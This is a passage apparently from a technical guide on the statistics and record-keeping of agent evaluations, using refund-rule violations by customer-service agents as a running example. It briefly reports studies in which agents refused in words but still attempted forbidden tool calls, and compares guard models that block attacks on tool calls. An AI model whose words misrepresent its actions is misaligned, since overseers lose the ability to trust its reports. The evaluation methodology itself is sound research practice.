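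The gain from sharing events was smaller when the intervention changed more of the simulation or had more time to change it. Sharing events will therefore probably help more when comparing two policies that differ by one rule than when comparing two model families that approach the task differently. It may help less on long tasks than on short ones.

### Comparing arms or measuring one arm

Sakib's study is closer to the running example because it uses a language model with unreliable tools. It divides the variance of the results on a task into two parts:

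total variance = environment variance + remaining variance.

The environment part measures how much the average result changes from one set of tool faults to another. The remainder is the variation among runs with the same set of faults. It includes the model's own randomness and cases where a fault ruins one run but the agent recovers from it in another.

To estimate the two parts, Sakib ran 16 tasks under eight sets of faults each, with eight runs per set. The environment accounted for 33% to 38% of the variance before training and 44% to 53% after. Sakib had adjusted the faults to make luck matter, so these figures don't show how much it matters in other tests. An earlier version of the simulator gave 3%, which is about what this method gives when the environment has no effect.

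Sharing the faults removes the environment's contribution to the difference between two runs of the same agent. If the environment accounts for 35% of the variance, the variance of the difference falls by 35%, which improves precision as much as doing about 1.5 times as many runs. At 50%, the improvement is the same as from doing twice as many. Two different arms gain this much only if they react to the faults in similar ways. If policy B tells the agent to retry failed calls and policy A doesn't, a timeout will hurt A more, and some of the timeout's effect will remain in the difference.

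Sharing has the opposite effect on the estimate of one agent's own average. If eight runs of an agent have the same faults, an unlucky set lowers all eight results together. Sakib gives a formula for the number of independent runs that k such runs are worth:

k / [1 + (k − 1) × environment share].

With eight runs and an environment share of 35%, this gives 8/3.45, or about 2.3 runs. The evaluators would be able to compare the arms precisely but would have a poor estimate of how often either arm breaks the rules.

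Evaluators can avoid this by sharing draws between arms but not within an arm. In the running example, each of the 12 scenarios gets its own seed, which all six arms use. If the evaluators repeat a scenario, they choose a new seed and use it in every arm. If all 12 scenarios shared one seed and the first refund were identified only as "issue refund, attempt 1", it would fail in every scenario or in none.

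A more precise comparison between runs may not make training more effective. Training uses such comparisons to estimate a gradient, the direction in which to adjust the model. In a small mathematical example, Sakib found that sharing random draws cut the variance of the difference between runs from 0.495 to 0.450 but raised the variance of the gradient estimate from 0.0026 to 0.0058.

### Starting both arms from a saved state

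Evaluators can also have the arms share the first part of a run. They run one agent to a chosen point, save the full state, and restore a separate copy for each arm. Both arms then continue from the same history, including the same random events.

The saved state has to include more than the files or database. For customer-service agents, *Efficient Agent Evaluation via Diversity-Guided User Simulation* (2026) saves the conversation, the agent's memory, the simulated customer's state, the tool database and whose turn is next. All of these have to come from the same moment. *SPROUT* (2026) ensures this for coding agents by saving the files and conversation together after each turn. It also bans background processes, so nothing is still running when it saves.

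Replaying the agent's earlier actions is riskier than restoring a snapshot if the environment may already contain some of those actions' effects. *Belayer* (2026), a system for recovering from crashes during training, avoids such replays because they can duplicate lasting changes. For example, a repeated refund call could pay the customer twice.

The snapshot should also include the position in the list of random draws, as *OPTS-TTPO* (2026) does when it restores Atari games. This gives both arms the same next draw, but an extra random call in one arm can still make their later draws differ. *Continuation-Guided LLM Evolution of Program Policies and Goal Compilers in Craftax* (Gallego, 2026) compared pairs of programs that play a survival game. Each pair started from the same saved state and seed, but their draws diverged once the programs chose different actions. Event identifiers are therefore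 still useful after a restart.

#### Isolating one decision

A saved state makes it possible to measure the effect of a single decision. Meng, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Which Evidence-Seeking Decisions Matter*, did this for agents that answer questions by searching documents:

1. Save the state just before the agent acts.
2. Restore it twice. Take the agent's original action in one copy and an alternative in the other.
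3. Let the same unchanged agent finish both runs, sharing random draws where possible.
4. Subtract one final score from the other.

One pair gives a noisy estimate, so the effect of the decision is an average over many pairs. The effect also depends on the alternative and on the agent that finishes the runs. Asking a customer for confirmation may look valuable compared with issuing a refund immediately, but not compared with looking up the order first. Meng and colleagues choose the alternative using only what came before the decision, because someone who had seen the original action could make a bad one look good by picking something worse.

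The final score matters more than whether the next step succeeds. In Gallego's example, one detour succeeds 90% of the time but leaves the player so weak that it then wins only 20% of the time, so its overall chance of winning is 18%. A detour that succeeds 80% of the time and leaves a 50% chance of winning is better, at 40% overall. Gallego also found that the changes that most helped a program reach the next level tended to improve its chances of reaching the last level less, or even reduce them.

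Starting two runs from the same state doesn't remove the randomness that follows. *Bridge Evidence* (2026) deletes one document from an agent's search results, replays the run from that point, and attributes everything the agent then does differently to the missing document. That is justified only if the agent would have repeated its original run exactly with the document still there. Replaying the run from the same point without deleting anything would show how much the agent's behavior varies by chance.

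#### What a shared start leaves out

A comparison that starts from a saved state doesn't measure whether or how each arm would have reached that state. Suppose the agent can break a rule only when a customer demands a refund that the rules forbid. Under policy A, customers do this in 60% of conversations. Under policy B, the agent explains the rules early, so customers do this in only 20%. When a customer does demand one, the agent gives in half of the time under either policy.

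| | Policy A | Policy B | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conversations that reach the demand | 60% | 20% | −40 points |
| Violations from a state saved at the demand | 50% | 50% | 0 |
| Violations in complete runs | 30% | 10% | −20 points |

Starting both arms at the demand would make the policies look equally safe, although B prevents two thirds of the violations.

The saved history can also affect what happens next. *EgoVine* (2026) notes that an agent can reach the same physical state by different routes and see different things on the way. If the state comes from arm A, the agent in arm B reads a conversation that policy A shaped. The agents in the look-alike queues seemed to copy their own earlier decisions, so an agent under policy B might continue a pattern it would not have started. Taking half of the saved states from each arm and reporting the two halves separately would show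 whether the source of the history matters, but not how often each arm reaches such states.

de Pastor (2026), in *Paired Exact-Reset Evaluation of a Prediction-Derived Medium-to-Full World-Model Cascade*, tested every candidate action from the same restored states in two physics simulators. The paper states that this doesn't establish how well the system would perform in continuous use, where each choice affects the situations it faces next. Gallego's saved states came from the existing program, which may reach different situations from the revised one. Gallego therefore used restarts to test individual changes quickly, then ran the revised program from the beginning in new worlds before accepting it.

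## Model randomness and how often to repeat a scenario

When arms share random events, the model's outputs still vary between runs. This happens even at temperature 0, where the model should always take its most probable token, so evaluators have to decide how often to repeat each scenario.

### Why temperature 0 still gives different outputs

Computers round the numbers inside a model, so the order of additions can change the result. In an extreme example from Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, a computer calculates (0.1 + 10²⁰) − 10²⁰ as 0, but 0.1 + (10²⁰ − 10²⁰) as 0.1.

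*Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?* (Yuan, Li and colleagues, 2025) attributes the changing order to the way a graphics processor schedules its parallel threads. Thinking Machines Lab argues that the main cause is instead variation in batch size. It ran the same matrix multiplication 1,000 times on one processor and got exactly the same result each time. But a server handles many users' requests together in a batch, and the fastest way to divide up a sum depends on the size of the batch. The same request can therefore produce slightly different numbers depending on how busy the server is.

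These differences matter when two tokens are almost tied. In an example from Yuan and colleagues, a model gave "know" a probability of 49.75% and "have" 43.91% in one run. In another run on the same question, "have" got 46.65% and "know" 46.64%, so the model chose "have" instead. Each new token depends on the ones before it, so one changed word can change the rest of the response.

Thinking Machines Lab sent the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" to Qwen3-235B 1,000 times at temperature 0 and got 80 different completions. The most common one appeared only 78 times. All 1,000 completions were identical for the first 102 tokens. At the next token, 992 continued with "Queens, New York" as Feynman's birthplace and eight with "New York City".

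The effect on scores can be large when a test is small. Yuan and colleagues ran four models at temperature 0 on 12 setups that varied the processor type (two types), the number of processors (two or four) and the batch size (three sizes). With the common 16-bit number format BF16, the accuracy of DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B on the maths test AIME'24 had a standard deviation of 9.15 percentage points across the setups. The paper's headline figure of "up to 9%" comes from this result, which amounts to fewer than three of the test's 30 problems. On a test of 500 maths problems, the same model's standard deviation was 1.04 points.

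### Making the outputs repeatable

One solution is to do the additions in the same order whatever the batch size. When Thinking Machines Lab did this, all 1,000 completions were identical, but generation was slower. A job that took 26 seconds with the standard software took 55 seconds at first, and 42 after an improvement. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) reports a smaller slowdown of about 34% for a later version.

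Another solution is to round less. With 32-bit numbers, the variation that Yuan and colleagues measured on AIME'24 almost disappeared, but running the model took twice the memory and time. Their compromise, LayerCast, stores the model in 16 bits and calculates in 32, which uses 34% less memory than running fully in 32 bits. Fixing the order of operations for every batch size does not ensure the same result on different hardware. *Deterministic Inference across Tensor Parallel Sizes That Eliminates Training-Inference Mismatch* extends the fixed-order approach to servers that split a model across different numbers of processors.

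In late 2026, the two main open engines, vLLM and SGLang, both offer a repeatable mode, but neither uses it by default. vLLM's *Batch Invariance* describes the mode as a beta feature and lists the models vLLM's developers have checked, including gpt-oss-120b and DeepSeek-V3.1. SGLang's *Deterministic Inference* also covers temperatures above 0, where a seed determines the random draws. If a request doesn't specify a seed, SGLang's mode uses 42. An evaluator who repeats a scenario five times without changing the seed could therefore get five copies of one trajectory and mistake them for evidence that the agent is perfectly consistent.

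Repeatability is less certain with hosted services. OpenAI's *Reproducible outputs with the seed parameter* describes repeatable sampling as a "best effort", not a guarantee. In the OpenAI forum thread *Is the seed parameter getting deprecated?*, a user reports that one interface now marks the seed setting as deprecated and that the newer one lacks it. OpenAI also warns that the available settings differ between models, particularly for newer reasoning models. Microsoft's *Reproducible output* says that responses still often vary when the seed and system fingerprint match, and that longer responses tend to vary more.

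Evaluators can't set the temperature to 0 on some models. OpenRouter's *Claude 5 Sonnet Migration Guide* says the model no longer supports a temperature setting and ignores any value it receives, and OpenRouter says the same of Claude Opus 4.7. A harness that sends "temperature 0" to either model through OpenRouter will run without an error, and its log will list a setting that had no effect.

Repeatable outputs are useful for finding bugs and checking someone else's run, but they don't replace repeated runs. If an agent is about equally likely to ask for confirmation or issue a refund, a deterministic engine will produce the same choice every time. The evaluator would record a violation rate of 0% or 100% without learning how close the decision was. To make results reproducible, Yuan and colleagues recommend averaging several runs with random sampling if there is enough computing power,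 and using 32-bit numbers for a single run at temperature 0.

### How much an agent's score varies

The best evidence on agents comes from Bjarnason and colleagues. In 60,000 trajectories from the benchmark SWE-bench Verified, they found that scores varied by 2.2 to 6.0 points between single runs. They tested three models in two harnesses, each at its usual temperature and at 0. The table shows the average percentage of tasks solved and the standard deviation across ten runs.

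| Model | Temperature | nano-agent harness | R2E-Gym harness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B | 0.6 | 16.4 ± 0.7 | 23.9 ± 1.4 |
| Qwen3-32B | 0 | 16.4 ± 1.2 | 22.3 ± 1.8 |
| DeepSWE-preview | 1.0 | 31.4 ± 1.0 | 34.4 ± 1.5 |
| DeepSWE-preview | 0 | 20.4 ± 1.0 | 19.2 ± 1.5 |
| Devstral-2 | 0.2 | 63.5 ± 1.1 | 34.9 ± 1.5 |
| Devstral-2 | 0 | 63.8 ± 1.6 | 35.4 ± 1.7 |

Temperature 0 did not reduce the standard deviation in any of the six comparisons. It appears to have increased the standard deviation in four, although ten runs give only a rough estimate. It also cut DeepSWE-preview's score by 11 points in one harness and 15 in the other, so an evaluator who chooses temperature 0 for consistency may test a noticeably worse agent.

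Runs of the same task usually diverged within the first 1% of the trajectory. For DeepSWE-preview with nano-agent, the median point of divergence was token 5 at temperature 1.0 and token 56 at temperature 0. In one task, Qwen3-32B had to change how a program steps through pages of results. Two runs at temperature 0 had the same first 93 tokens, then one continued with "Let me search" and the other with "Let me check". The first run searched a single file and put its new code in the wrong place, which broke the program. The second searched the whole folder and solved the task.

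SWE-bench Verified is no longer a good test of capability. Epoch AI's September 2026 page on the benchmark reports OpenAI's view that it has lost its value, because models had seen some of the problems in training and many of the audited tests rejected correct solutions. The finding about variation is still valid because it comes from comparing each agent with itself on the same tasks. Newer models also vary between attempts. In *SaaS-Bench*, Shi, Li and colleagues (2026) gave four models three attempts at office tasks that typically take more than 100 steps. Taking the best of the three raised the average score by about 8 points over a single attempt.

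A standard deviation of 1.5 points in a score averaged over 500 tasks implies a variance of 500 × 0.015² = 0.11 per task. With only 12 similar tasks, a single run's score would have a standard deviation of √(0.11/12), or almost 10 points. The difference between two such agents' scores would have a standard deviation of about 14 points from run-to-run randomness alone.

Bjarnason and colleagues also calculate how many runs a comparison needs. With a standard deviation of 1.5 points, an 80% chance of detecting a real difference requires two runs per agent for a 5-point difference, nine for a 2-point difference, and 36 for a 1-point difference. These figures apply only to the 500 tasks in the benchmark, because they leave out uncertainty from the choice of tasks.

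### More scenarios or more repeats?

The two sources of error are *sampling noise*, the variation between repeated runs of an arm in one scenario, and *scenario noise*, the variation that comes from the choice of scenarios. A formula shows how each affects D, the average difference between policies A and B.

Suppose that in a given scenario the agent breaks the rule with probability p under A and q under B. The true difference in that scenario is q − p. Let S be the variance of this true difference across scenarios. With one run per arm, the measured difference has a sampling variance of p(1 − p) + q(1 − q), and V is the average of this over scenarios. If the environment is random, V also includes any luck that shared events don't cancel. The variance of D then follows in three steps:

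1. Averaging K repeats in each arm reduces the sampling variance from V to V/K.
2. The measured differences vary across scenarios because the true differences vary and because each measurement has an error. The errors average zero in every scenario, so the two variances add up to S + V/K.
3. Averaging over N independently chosen scenarios divides this sum by N.

The result is

variance of D = (S + V/K) / N.

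Suppose one model from the running example faces two equally common kinds of scenario. In the first, the agent breaks the rule 10% of the time under A and 40% under B. In the second, it breaks the rule 20% of the time under A and 10% under B. The true differences are +30 and −10 points, with a variance, S, of 0.04, so D should be 10 points. The sampling variances are 0.33 and 0.25, which average to a V of 0.29. The table gives the standard error of D, the square root of its variance, for several plans.

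| Scenarios | Repeats | Runs per arm | Standard error of D |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 | 1 | 12 | 16.6 points |
| 12 | 3 | 36 | 10.7 points |
| 12 | 5 | 60 | 9.0 points |
| 30 | 2 | 60 | 7.9 points |
| 60 | 1 | 60 | 7.4 points |

With 60 runs per arm, running 60 scenarios once each is the most precise plan. Sampling noise adds the same variance to all three 60-run plans, because V/K divided by N is V divided by the total number of runs. Only adding scenarios reduces scenario noise, so the standard error for 12 scenarios cannot fall below √(0.04/12), or 5.8 points, however many times each one is repeated. Even with the best plan in the table, a true difference of 10 points is only 1.3 standard errors from zero.

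This assumes that the 60 scenarios are independent, and not five variants of each of 12 templates.

Repeats become more attractive when scenarios are expensive to write and check. If a new scenario costs c times as much as running one repeat in both arms, the formula gives the best number of repeats as

K = √(c × V / S).

In the worked case, V/S is 7.25. If writing a scenario costs as much as running one repeat, the best K is about 3. If it costs four times as much, the best K is about 5. When the formula gives a number below 1, one run per scenario is enough.

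Repeats are also the right choice when the conclusion concerns only the scenarios in the test. For example, a company may care only about 12 specific situations that its agent must handle. The formula then omits scenario noise. In the worked case, running each scenario five times instead of once reduces the standard error from 15.5 points to 7.0.

### Which kind of noise is larger

Wang measured sampling noise and scenario noise for more than 100,000 pairs of models on tests of correctness. When both models answered the same questions, sampling noise was usually larger. On the maths test MATH500, the standard error from scenario noise was typically less than half that from sampling noise. Pairing cancels much of the scenario noise but none of the sampling noise, because the two models' random draws are independent.

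Pairing and averaging therefore work best together. Wang shows this with HumanEval, a set of 164 programming problems, for models that solve about half of them:

| Method | Smallest significant difference |
|---|---|
| Unpaired, one answer per problem | 11 points |
| Unpaired, many answers averaged | 8 points |
| Paired, one answer per problem | 8 points |
| Paired, many answers averaged | 2–4 points |

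Averaging alone leaves the scenario noise, and pairing alone leaves the sampling noise. Either method alone lowers the threshold by only 3 points, while using both lowers it by at least 7.

Wang's other example compares two ways of training the same starting model, tested on SWE-bench Verified. The paired difference had a z-score (the difference divided by its standard error) of 1.7, below the usual threshold of 1.96. Averaging each task's results over five consecutive saved versions of each model raised the z-score to 3.5. This is close to what the budget formula predicts. Scenario noise in this comparison was about a sixth of sampling noise, measured as standard errors, so five repeats should multiply the z-score by about 2.1, to 3.6. However, the five versions came from different points in training, so the result describes an average over that stretch and not one fixed model.

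The balance between sampling noise and scenario noise can differ in other settings. On the coding test CRUXEval, sampling noise was larger at temperature 0.8 and scenario noise was larger at 0.2, though the total hardly changed. Wang's data also contain no tests of rule-breaking. Two versions of one policy may affect every scenario in much the same way, which would make S small. If a policy helps in some scenarios and does harm in others, S would be large and repeats would add little.

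Wang offers a rule of thumb for planning a test of correctness with one run per scenario. If both models succeed with average probability p, the variance of the paired difference in a single scenario is about p(1 − p). At p = 20% this gives 0.16, about half the 0.33 in the worked case. The rule assumes that the agent almost always succeeds in some scenarios and almost always fails in others, so fewer outcomes depend on luck than in the worked case, where every outcome is uncertain. Evaluators who expect many borderline scenarios should plan for more noise than the rule gives.

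### Measuring the noise in a pilot

Evaluators can estimate S and V from a pilot with at least two repeats in every arm:

1. For each scenario and arm, calculate the variance of the repeats, dividing by K − 1.
2. Add the two arms' variances in each scenario and average the sums over scenarios. This estimates V.
3. Average the repeats within each arm, take the difference between the arms in each scenario, and calculate the variance of these differences.
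4. Subtract V/K from the result to estimate S.

The subtraction is necessary because an average of a few runs still depends partly on luck. Even if two arms are identical, their averages will differ in most scenarios, and without the subtraction those differences would count as scenario noise. In Wang's test with five answers per question, omitting the subtraction made the estimate of scenario noise wrong by about 70%, even with 2,000 questions. In a small pilot, the corrected estimate can fall below zero. That means the pilot was too small to measure S, and it is not evidence that all scenarios respond alike.

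Calculating the sampling noise scenario by scenario is also important. Some researchers instead calculate the standard deviation of the overall scores from a few complete runs. In a simulation with 100 questions and five runs, Wang found that this estimate had about 500 times the variance of the one based on individual questions.

The evaluators can then choose K before the main comparison and use it in every arm. Adding repeats only where the first result looks surprising would recheck unlucky results but not lucky ones.

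### Estimating reliability from a few trials

An agent that handles the same kind of request all day has many chances to break a rule, so the probability that it follows the rule every time may matter more to a company than its average violation rate. Researchers write the probability of succeeding in all of k attempts as pass^k, which can be far below the average success rate. In Bjarnason and colleagues' study, DeepSWE-preview with R2E-Gym solved 34.4% of tasks on average at its usual temperature. It solved 52.9% at least once in five attempts, but only 15.5% in all five.

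Measuring pass^k directly takes at least k runs of every scenario, and extrapolating from fewer runs is risky. Suppose an agent follows a rule 97% of the time. It has an 86% chance of following the rule in all five runs of a scenario. An evaluator who saw those five successes and assumed a 100% success rate would predict no violations in 60 attempts, but the probability of 60 attempts without a violation is 0.97⁶⁰, or 16%.

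In *Few Trials, Many Metrics*, Tironi, Maia Polo and Mesquita (2026) reduce this error by pooling the results from all the questions. They count the successes on each question and use those counts to fit a mixture of beta distributions, a flexible curve that describes how the success probability varies across questions. If many questions have four successes out of five, for example, some of those with five out of five probably have a true rate below 100%. The fitted curve then gives pass^k for any k.

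They tested the method on 104 combinations of model and benchmark, using 80 recorded trials per question as the reference. From ten trials, the average error in pass^60 was 4.9 points, compared with 12.0 for the simple extrapolation. With five trials, the method worked much better on a science test with 3,600 questions than on maths tests with 30 to 53 questions, where its average errors were about 5 to 7 points. These five-trial errors are averaged across pass^60 and a related measure of success over repeated attempts.

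The method can't make up for a shortage of scenarios. With 30 questions and five trials each, the 95% intervals were 25 to 30 points wide, and an interval from 12 scenarios would probably be wider. Tironi and colleagues tested the method only on reasoning questions and assume that attempts at the same question are independent. An agent that remembers earlier customers would violate that assumption. They recommend the direct calculation instead when there are at least k trials per question.

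## Keeping records from which every metric can be recomputed

Language models rarely repeat a run exactly, so an evaluator who keeps only the scores can't check them later. Evaluators therefore need to save each trajectory and the *reporting rule*, the procedure that turns trajectories into a score. The rule covers how to find the agent's answer, how to grade it, and what to do with failed runs.

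### What to save

The record needs one row per run and a log of everything that happened during the run, in order. The example below comes from a policy that requires approval before any refund above $50.

| Field | What to save | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Identifiers | Scenario, policy, model family, repeat | 7, B, family 2, repeat 1 |
| Inputs | Starting state and full prompt, with hashes | Two files |
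| Event log | Messages, attempted tool calls and results, in order | Four tool calls, shown below |
| Final state | The database or files after the run | $80 refunded, approval on file |
| Stop reason | Finished, step limit, token limit, timeout or crash | Finished |
| Errors | Failures of the tools, model service or harness | None |
| Versions | Model, harness, tools and settings | Entry in the manifest |
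| Judge outputs | Full replies from any model that graded the run | None, because code grades this rule |
| Scoring code | The code and its version | Refund rule, version 2 |

The tool calls in this run were:

| Event | Tool call | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Look up order 1138 | Delivered, price $80 |
| 2 | Refund $80 on order 1138 | Paid |
| 3 | Request approval for order 1138 | Approved |
| 4 | Close the ticket | Closed |

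Suppose the reporting rule counts a violation when the agent tries to refund more than $50 before it has approval for that order. Anyone with the log can then derive the score:

1. Find every attempted refund above $50. There is one, event 2.
2. Look for an earlier approval of the same order. The only approval is event 3, which came too late.
3. Score the run as a violation, so Y(B, 7) = 1.
4. Compare it with the same model's run under policy A. If the agent asked for approval first in that run, Y(A, 7) = 0 and d(7) = 1. This scenario then adds 1/12, or 8.3 percentage points, to D for that family.

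The final state would not reveal this violation, because the database contains both the refund and the approval. The log also has to include calls that a safeguard blocked. In *Mind the GAP*, Cartagena and Teixeira (2026) tested whether agents that refuse a request in words also refuse it in their actions. They counted every forbidden tool call an agent attempted, including those a safeguard would stop, and a log of only successful calls would not allow that count.

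The harness should write an entry when each run starts and another when it ends, so that crashed runs still appear in the record. Masters and colleagues found that the code for SWE-agent, a coding agent, removes tasks from its results file if they crash or exceed their budget. Their own record format only allows additions, so a corrected grade appears as a new entry and the old one stays. Storage is rarely an obstacle, since the *τ-bench* runs they converted to this format take up about 91 kilobytes each, and 72 runs of that size would need less than 7 megabytes.

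### How much the reporting rule can change a score

Verma had Qwen3-8B answer the 1,319 GSM8K maths problems once, then scored the same text with three rules for finding the answer.

| Rule | Correct answers | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Last number in the response | 1,192 | 90.37% |
| Number after the marker "####" | 1,159 | 87.87% |
| Number after phrases such as "answer is", or at the end of an equation | 720 | 54.59% |

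The third rule often picked up a number from an intermediate step. The experiment doesn't show which rule is most accurate. Finding that out would require checking a sample of responses by hand. In a paired comparison, the choice of rule matters most if the arms produce responses in different styles. If policy B tells the agent to explain its answer afterwards, the last number in the response may come from the explanation, and B will lose points because of its style.

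Another of Verma's results shows why the records matter. In the token-limit experiment, the same model scored 92.04% with a limit of 512 tokens. Verma lists the same limit, test set, engine version and decoding method for the extraction experiment, but there the model scored no higher than 90.37% under any of the three extraction rules. The prompt or the extraction rule may have differed, but readers can't check because the book doesn't include the run records.

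Masters and colleagues rescored public outputs from several benchmarks, changing only the reporting rule.

| Benchmark | What they changed | Difference in score |
|---|---|---|
| HumanEval (programming) | Test code or answer extraction | 0.6 points |
| GPQA (science questions) | Test code or answer extraction | 1.0 point |
| BrowseComp (web research) | Fixed rules or a model as grader | 4.17 points |
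| *τ-bench* (customer service) | Grading the final database or the tool calls | 16.9 points |
| MLE-Bench (machine-learning contests) | Counting above-median results or only gold medals | 20.9 points |

Changing the grader on *τ-bench* reversed the ranking of GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Neither grader is simply wrong. In the refund example, a check of the final database would find no problem, but a check of the calls would find a violation. The gap between the two MLE-Bench rates, 34.2% and 13.3%, is less worrying. They measure different achievements, so they mislead readers only if the report doesn't say which one it uses.

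The same paper lists 37 cases where different conventions can change a reported success rate, cost or running time. It classes only five as scoring the same output or request in two ways, and four of those concern tokens or cost. For example, one request to an Anthropic model counts as 260,421 or 130,213 input tokens, depending on how the software treats cached text. The fifth compares two different coding agents. The list shows that conventions vary widely, but the rescored benchmarks are better evidence of how much conventions affect success rates.

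### Failed and missing runs

Masters and colleagues also read the code of 50 popular repositories for training or evaluating agents. None reported the number of failed, crashed or skipped runs beside the headline score. The researchers sorted the repositories into three groups, counting one twice because two of its tests behave differently. In 11 entries, failures could change the headline score without notice. Another 31 dropped or absorbed failures without a visible count, and nine logged them elsewhere. They chose repositories by category, not at random, so the result may not hold for evaluation software in general.

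Testing tools can score the same failure differently. If a judge model's reply is unreadable, the code for the chatbot test MT-Bench leaves the answer being judged out of the average, while the testing tool promptfoo gives that answer a zero.

Two public submissions to SWE-bench Verified, both using the same version of GPT-4o, show the effect on a comparison. SWE-agent submitted no solution for 50 of the 500 tasks, and Agentless submitted none for four. The table uses 116 solved tasks for SWE-agent and 194 for Agentless, which are consistent with both gaps that Masters and colleagues report.

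| Treatment of missing solutions | SWE-agent | Agentless | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Count them as failures | 116/500 = 23.2% | 194/500 = 38.8% | 15.6 points |
| Leave them out | 116/450 = 25.8% | 194/496 = 39.1% | 13.3 points |

Agentless leads under both rules, but the size of its lead differs by 2.3 points between them. Leaving out missing solutions can raise an agent's score for giving up on hard tasks. It also breaks the pairing, because one score covers 450 tasks and the other 496. A paired analysis of submitted solutions would have to use only the tasks for which both agents submitted one.

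In a small comparison, dropping runs from one arm can make the arms look different when they aren't. Suppose an agent would break the rule in scenarios 1 to 4 under either policy, but its runs under policy B crash in scenarios 1 and 2 before it reaches the refund.

| Treatment of the two crashed runs | Violations under A | Violations under B | D |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drop them from B only | 4/12 | 2/10 | −13.3 points |
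| Drop scenarios 1 and 2 from both arms | 2/10 | 2/10 | 0 |
| Count them as no violation | 4/12 | 2/12 | −16.7 points |
| Count them as violations | 4/12 | 4/12 | 0 |

With the first treatment, B looks safer only because it crashed in two scenarios where the agent would have broken the rule. Dropping both scenarios from both arms restores the pairing, but the result then covers only ten scenarios. Dropping them is reasonable if something unrelated to the policy, such as a power cut, caused the crashes. If policy B made the agent repeat itself until it reached the step limit, dropping them would hide an effect of the policy.

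The last two rows give the range of possible values for D, from −16.7 points to 0, whatever the crashed runs would have shown. Reporting this range is safer than choosing how to treat crashed runs after seeing the results. If an agent breaks the rule before the run crashes, the log already records it, and the run should count as a violation.

Cartagena and Teixeira clearly report that they collected 18,144 rows, removed 648 duplicates and 76 errors, and analysed the remaining 17,420. All the duplicates came from two of the six models under one of the three prompts, so keeping them would have given those runs extra weight. A paired comparison should also list the errors by arm and scenario.

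### Asking new questions of saved runs

Evaluators can use saved trajectories to answer questions that a published score leaves open. In 4,855 responses in Cartagena and Teixeira's data, the model refused and revealed no private data in its text, so an evaluator who had saved only the final messages would have counted them all as safe. Masters and colleagues found that the agent had also made a forbidden tool call in 1,002 of these cases, or 20.6%.

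Masters and colleagues present this as a new analysis, but only the combined count is new. The mismatch between words and actions was already the original study's headline measure. The combined count pools six models and several test conditions, and most of the scenarios are designed to provoke misuse, so it doesn't show how often such mismatches happen in ordinary use.

*AgentPolicyForge* (Shang, Du and colleagues, 2026) provides a stronger example. It compares two guard models trained to check an agent's tool calls before they run, one using a fixed list of attack strategies and the other a list that grew during training. Both guards judged the same saved calls, and the researchers kept every judgement. Recalculating from these files reproduced the published error counts.

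The guards could respond to a suspicious call with "block" or the milder "verify", and the main analysis counted only "block" as stopping the call. The researchers then rescored the saved judgements, counting "verify" as stopping it too. The table shows how many of 535 attacks each guard missed in the main test.

| Responses that stop a call | Fixed list | Growing list |
|---|---|---|
| Only "block" | 58 | 44 |
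| "Block" or "verify" | 15 | 16 |

The advantage of the growing list disappears under the second rule, and the saved judgements also show why. The guard trained on the growing list stopped 15 attacks that the other guard had missed, but for 13 of them the other guard had answered "verify" where this one answered "block". The growing list had mainly led the guard to block calls that the other guard had also flagged.

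Under the second rule, both guards wrongly stopped 12.5% of harmless cases, up from about 7%. The researchers found all this without running a model again. However, they checked their own files, and they trained each guard only once, so another training run might give a different result.

### Verdicts from model judges

Some outcomes are hard to check with code, such as whether an agent explained a refusal clearly, so evaluators often use another language model to judge them. Anyone can recount the saved verdicts and get the same total. Running the judge again is a new measurement, even with the same prompt, because the verdicts may change.

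Ayyagari (2026), in *Pinned and Still Unstable*, ran four judges ten times each on identical inputs at temperature 0. The rate at which verdicts changed between runs ranged from 0.13% to 9.7%, depending on the judge and the test. *The Coin Flip Judge?* found rates of 2.8% and 7.9% for two other judges at temperature 0. All of the less stable judge's changes came from 7 of 29 questions, which suggests that verdicts change mainly on borderline cases. *Reliability without Validity* (2026) cites earlier work in which judges repeated their verdict more than 95% of the time at temperature 0, but as little as 70% at temperature 1.

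These changes may hardly affect the results of a large test. Ayyagari's main judge, Gemini 2.5 Pro, changed 4.9% of its verdicts on a test with 500 prompts, yet the same models formed the top group in all ten runs. But in a test with 12 scenarios, one changed verdict moves D by 8.3 points.

Evaluators should save the judge's full reply as well as the verdict they extract from it. In one of Ayyagari's pilots, the software could not read the verdict in about 24% of Gemini's replies. With the full replies, an evaluator can fix the software and recount. Otherwise they would have to ask the judge again, which may not be possible. For example, an older Gemini model that Ayyagari had planned to use became unavailable during the study.

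Saved trajectories also let evaluators add a second judge. Ayyagari listed 15 pairs of models in which one was expected to beat the other. The expected winner won in every run of the main judge for 12 pairs, but it won under every judge for only eight. If evaluators change the judge or its prompt, they should judge all arms again and keep the old verdicts in a separate column.

A consistent judge can still be wrong. *LLM Judges as Raters* (2026) compared the errors of model judges on student essays with the typical disagreement between two trained human raters. Even the best judge's error was smaller than this disagreement on only one of four essay sets. The judges repeated their scores reliably, but each erred in its own direction, so recounting their verdicts would reproduce the errors.

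### The rebuild test

To find out whether the records are complete, evaluators can ask someone outside the project to rebuild every table in the report from the files alone. This person has no access to the models or the original computers, and can't ask the evaluators for help. In the running example, the test has five steps:

1. Check the file hashes and confirm that all 72 planned runs have an entry, including failures.
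2. Join the runs by identifier and list any without a partner.
3. Run the supplied scoring code and compare every number with the report.
4. Write new code for the main metric from the written reporting rule, without looking at the supplied code.
5. Follow a few runs by hand from the event log to the table, including some that failed.

The fourth step is important because running the supplied code reproduces any mistakes in it. If the new code gives a different result, either the original code has a bug or the written rule leaves something out. In the refund example, two people might disagree about whether a refund of exactly $50 needs approval.

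Every number rebuilt from the records should match the original exactly, apart from rounding. Intervals that rely on random resampling also need a saved seed. Checks that rerun the models can't be this strict. *Developing and Maintaining an Open-Source Repository of AI Evaluations* (Abbas, Waggoner and Olive, 2025) describes checking new versions of published tests by running leading models on part of each test and accepting results within 5% of the original ones. Larger differences are fairly common because authors often leave out details such as the temperature. A rerun can differ because of the settings, the model or chance, while a mismatch in a rebuild can only come from the files, the code or the written rule.

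### What good records can't fix

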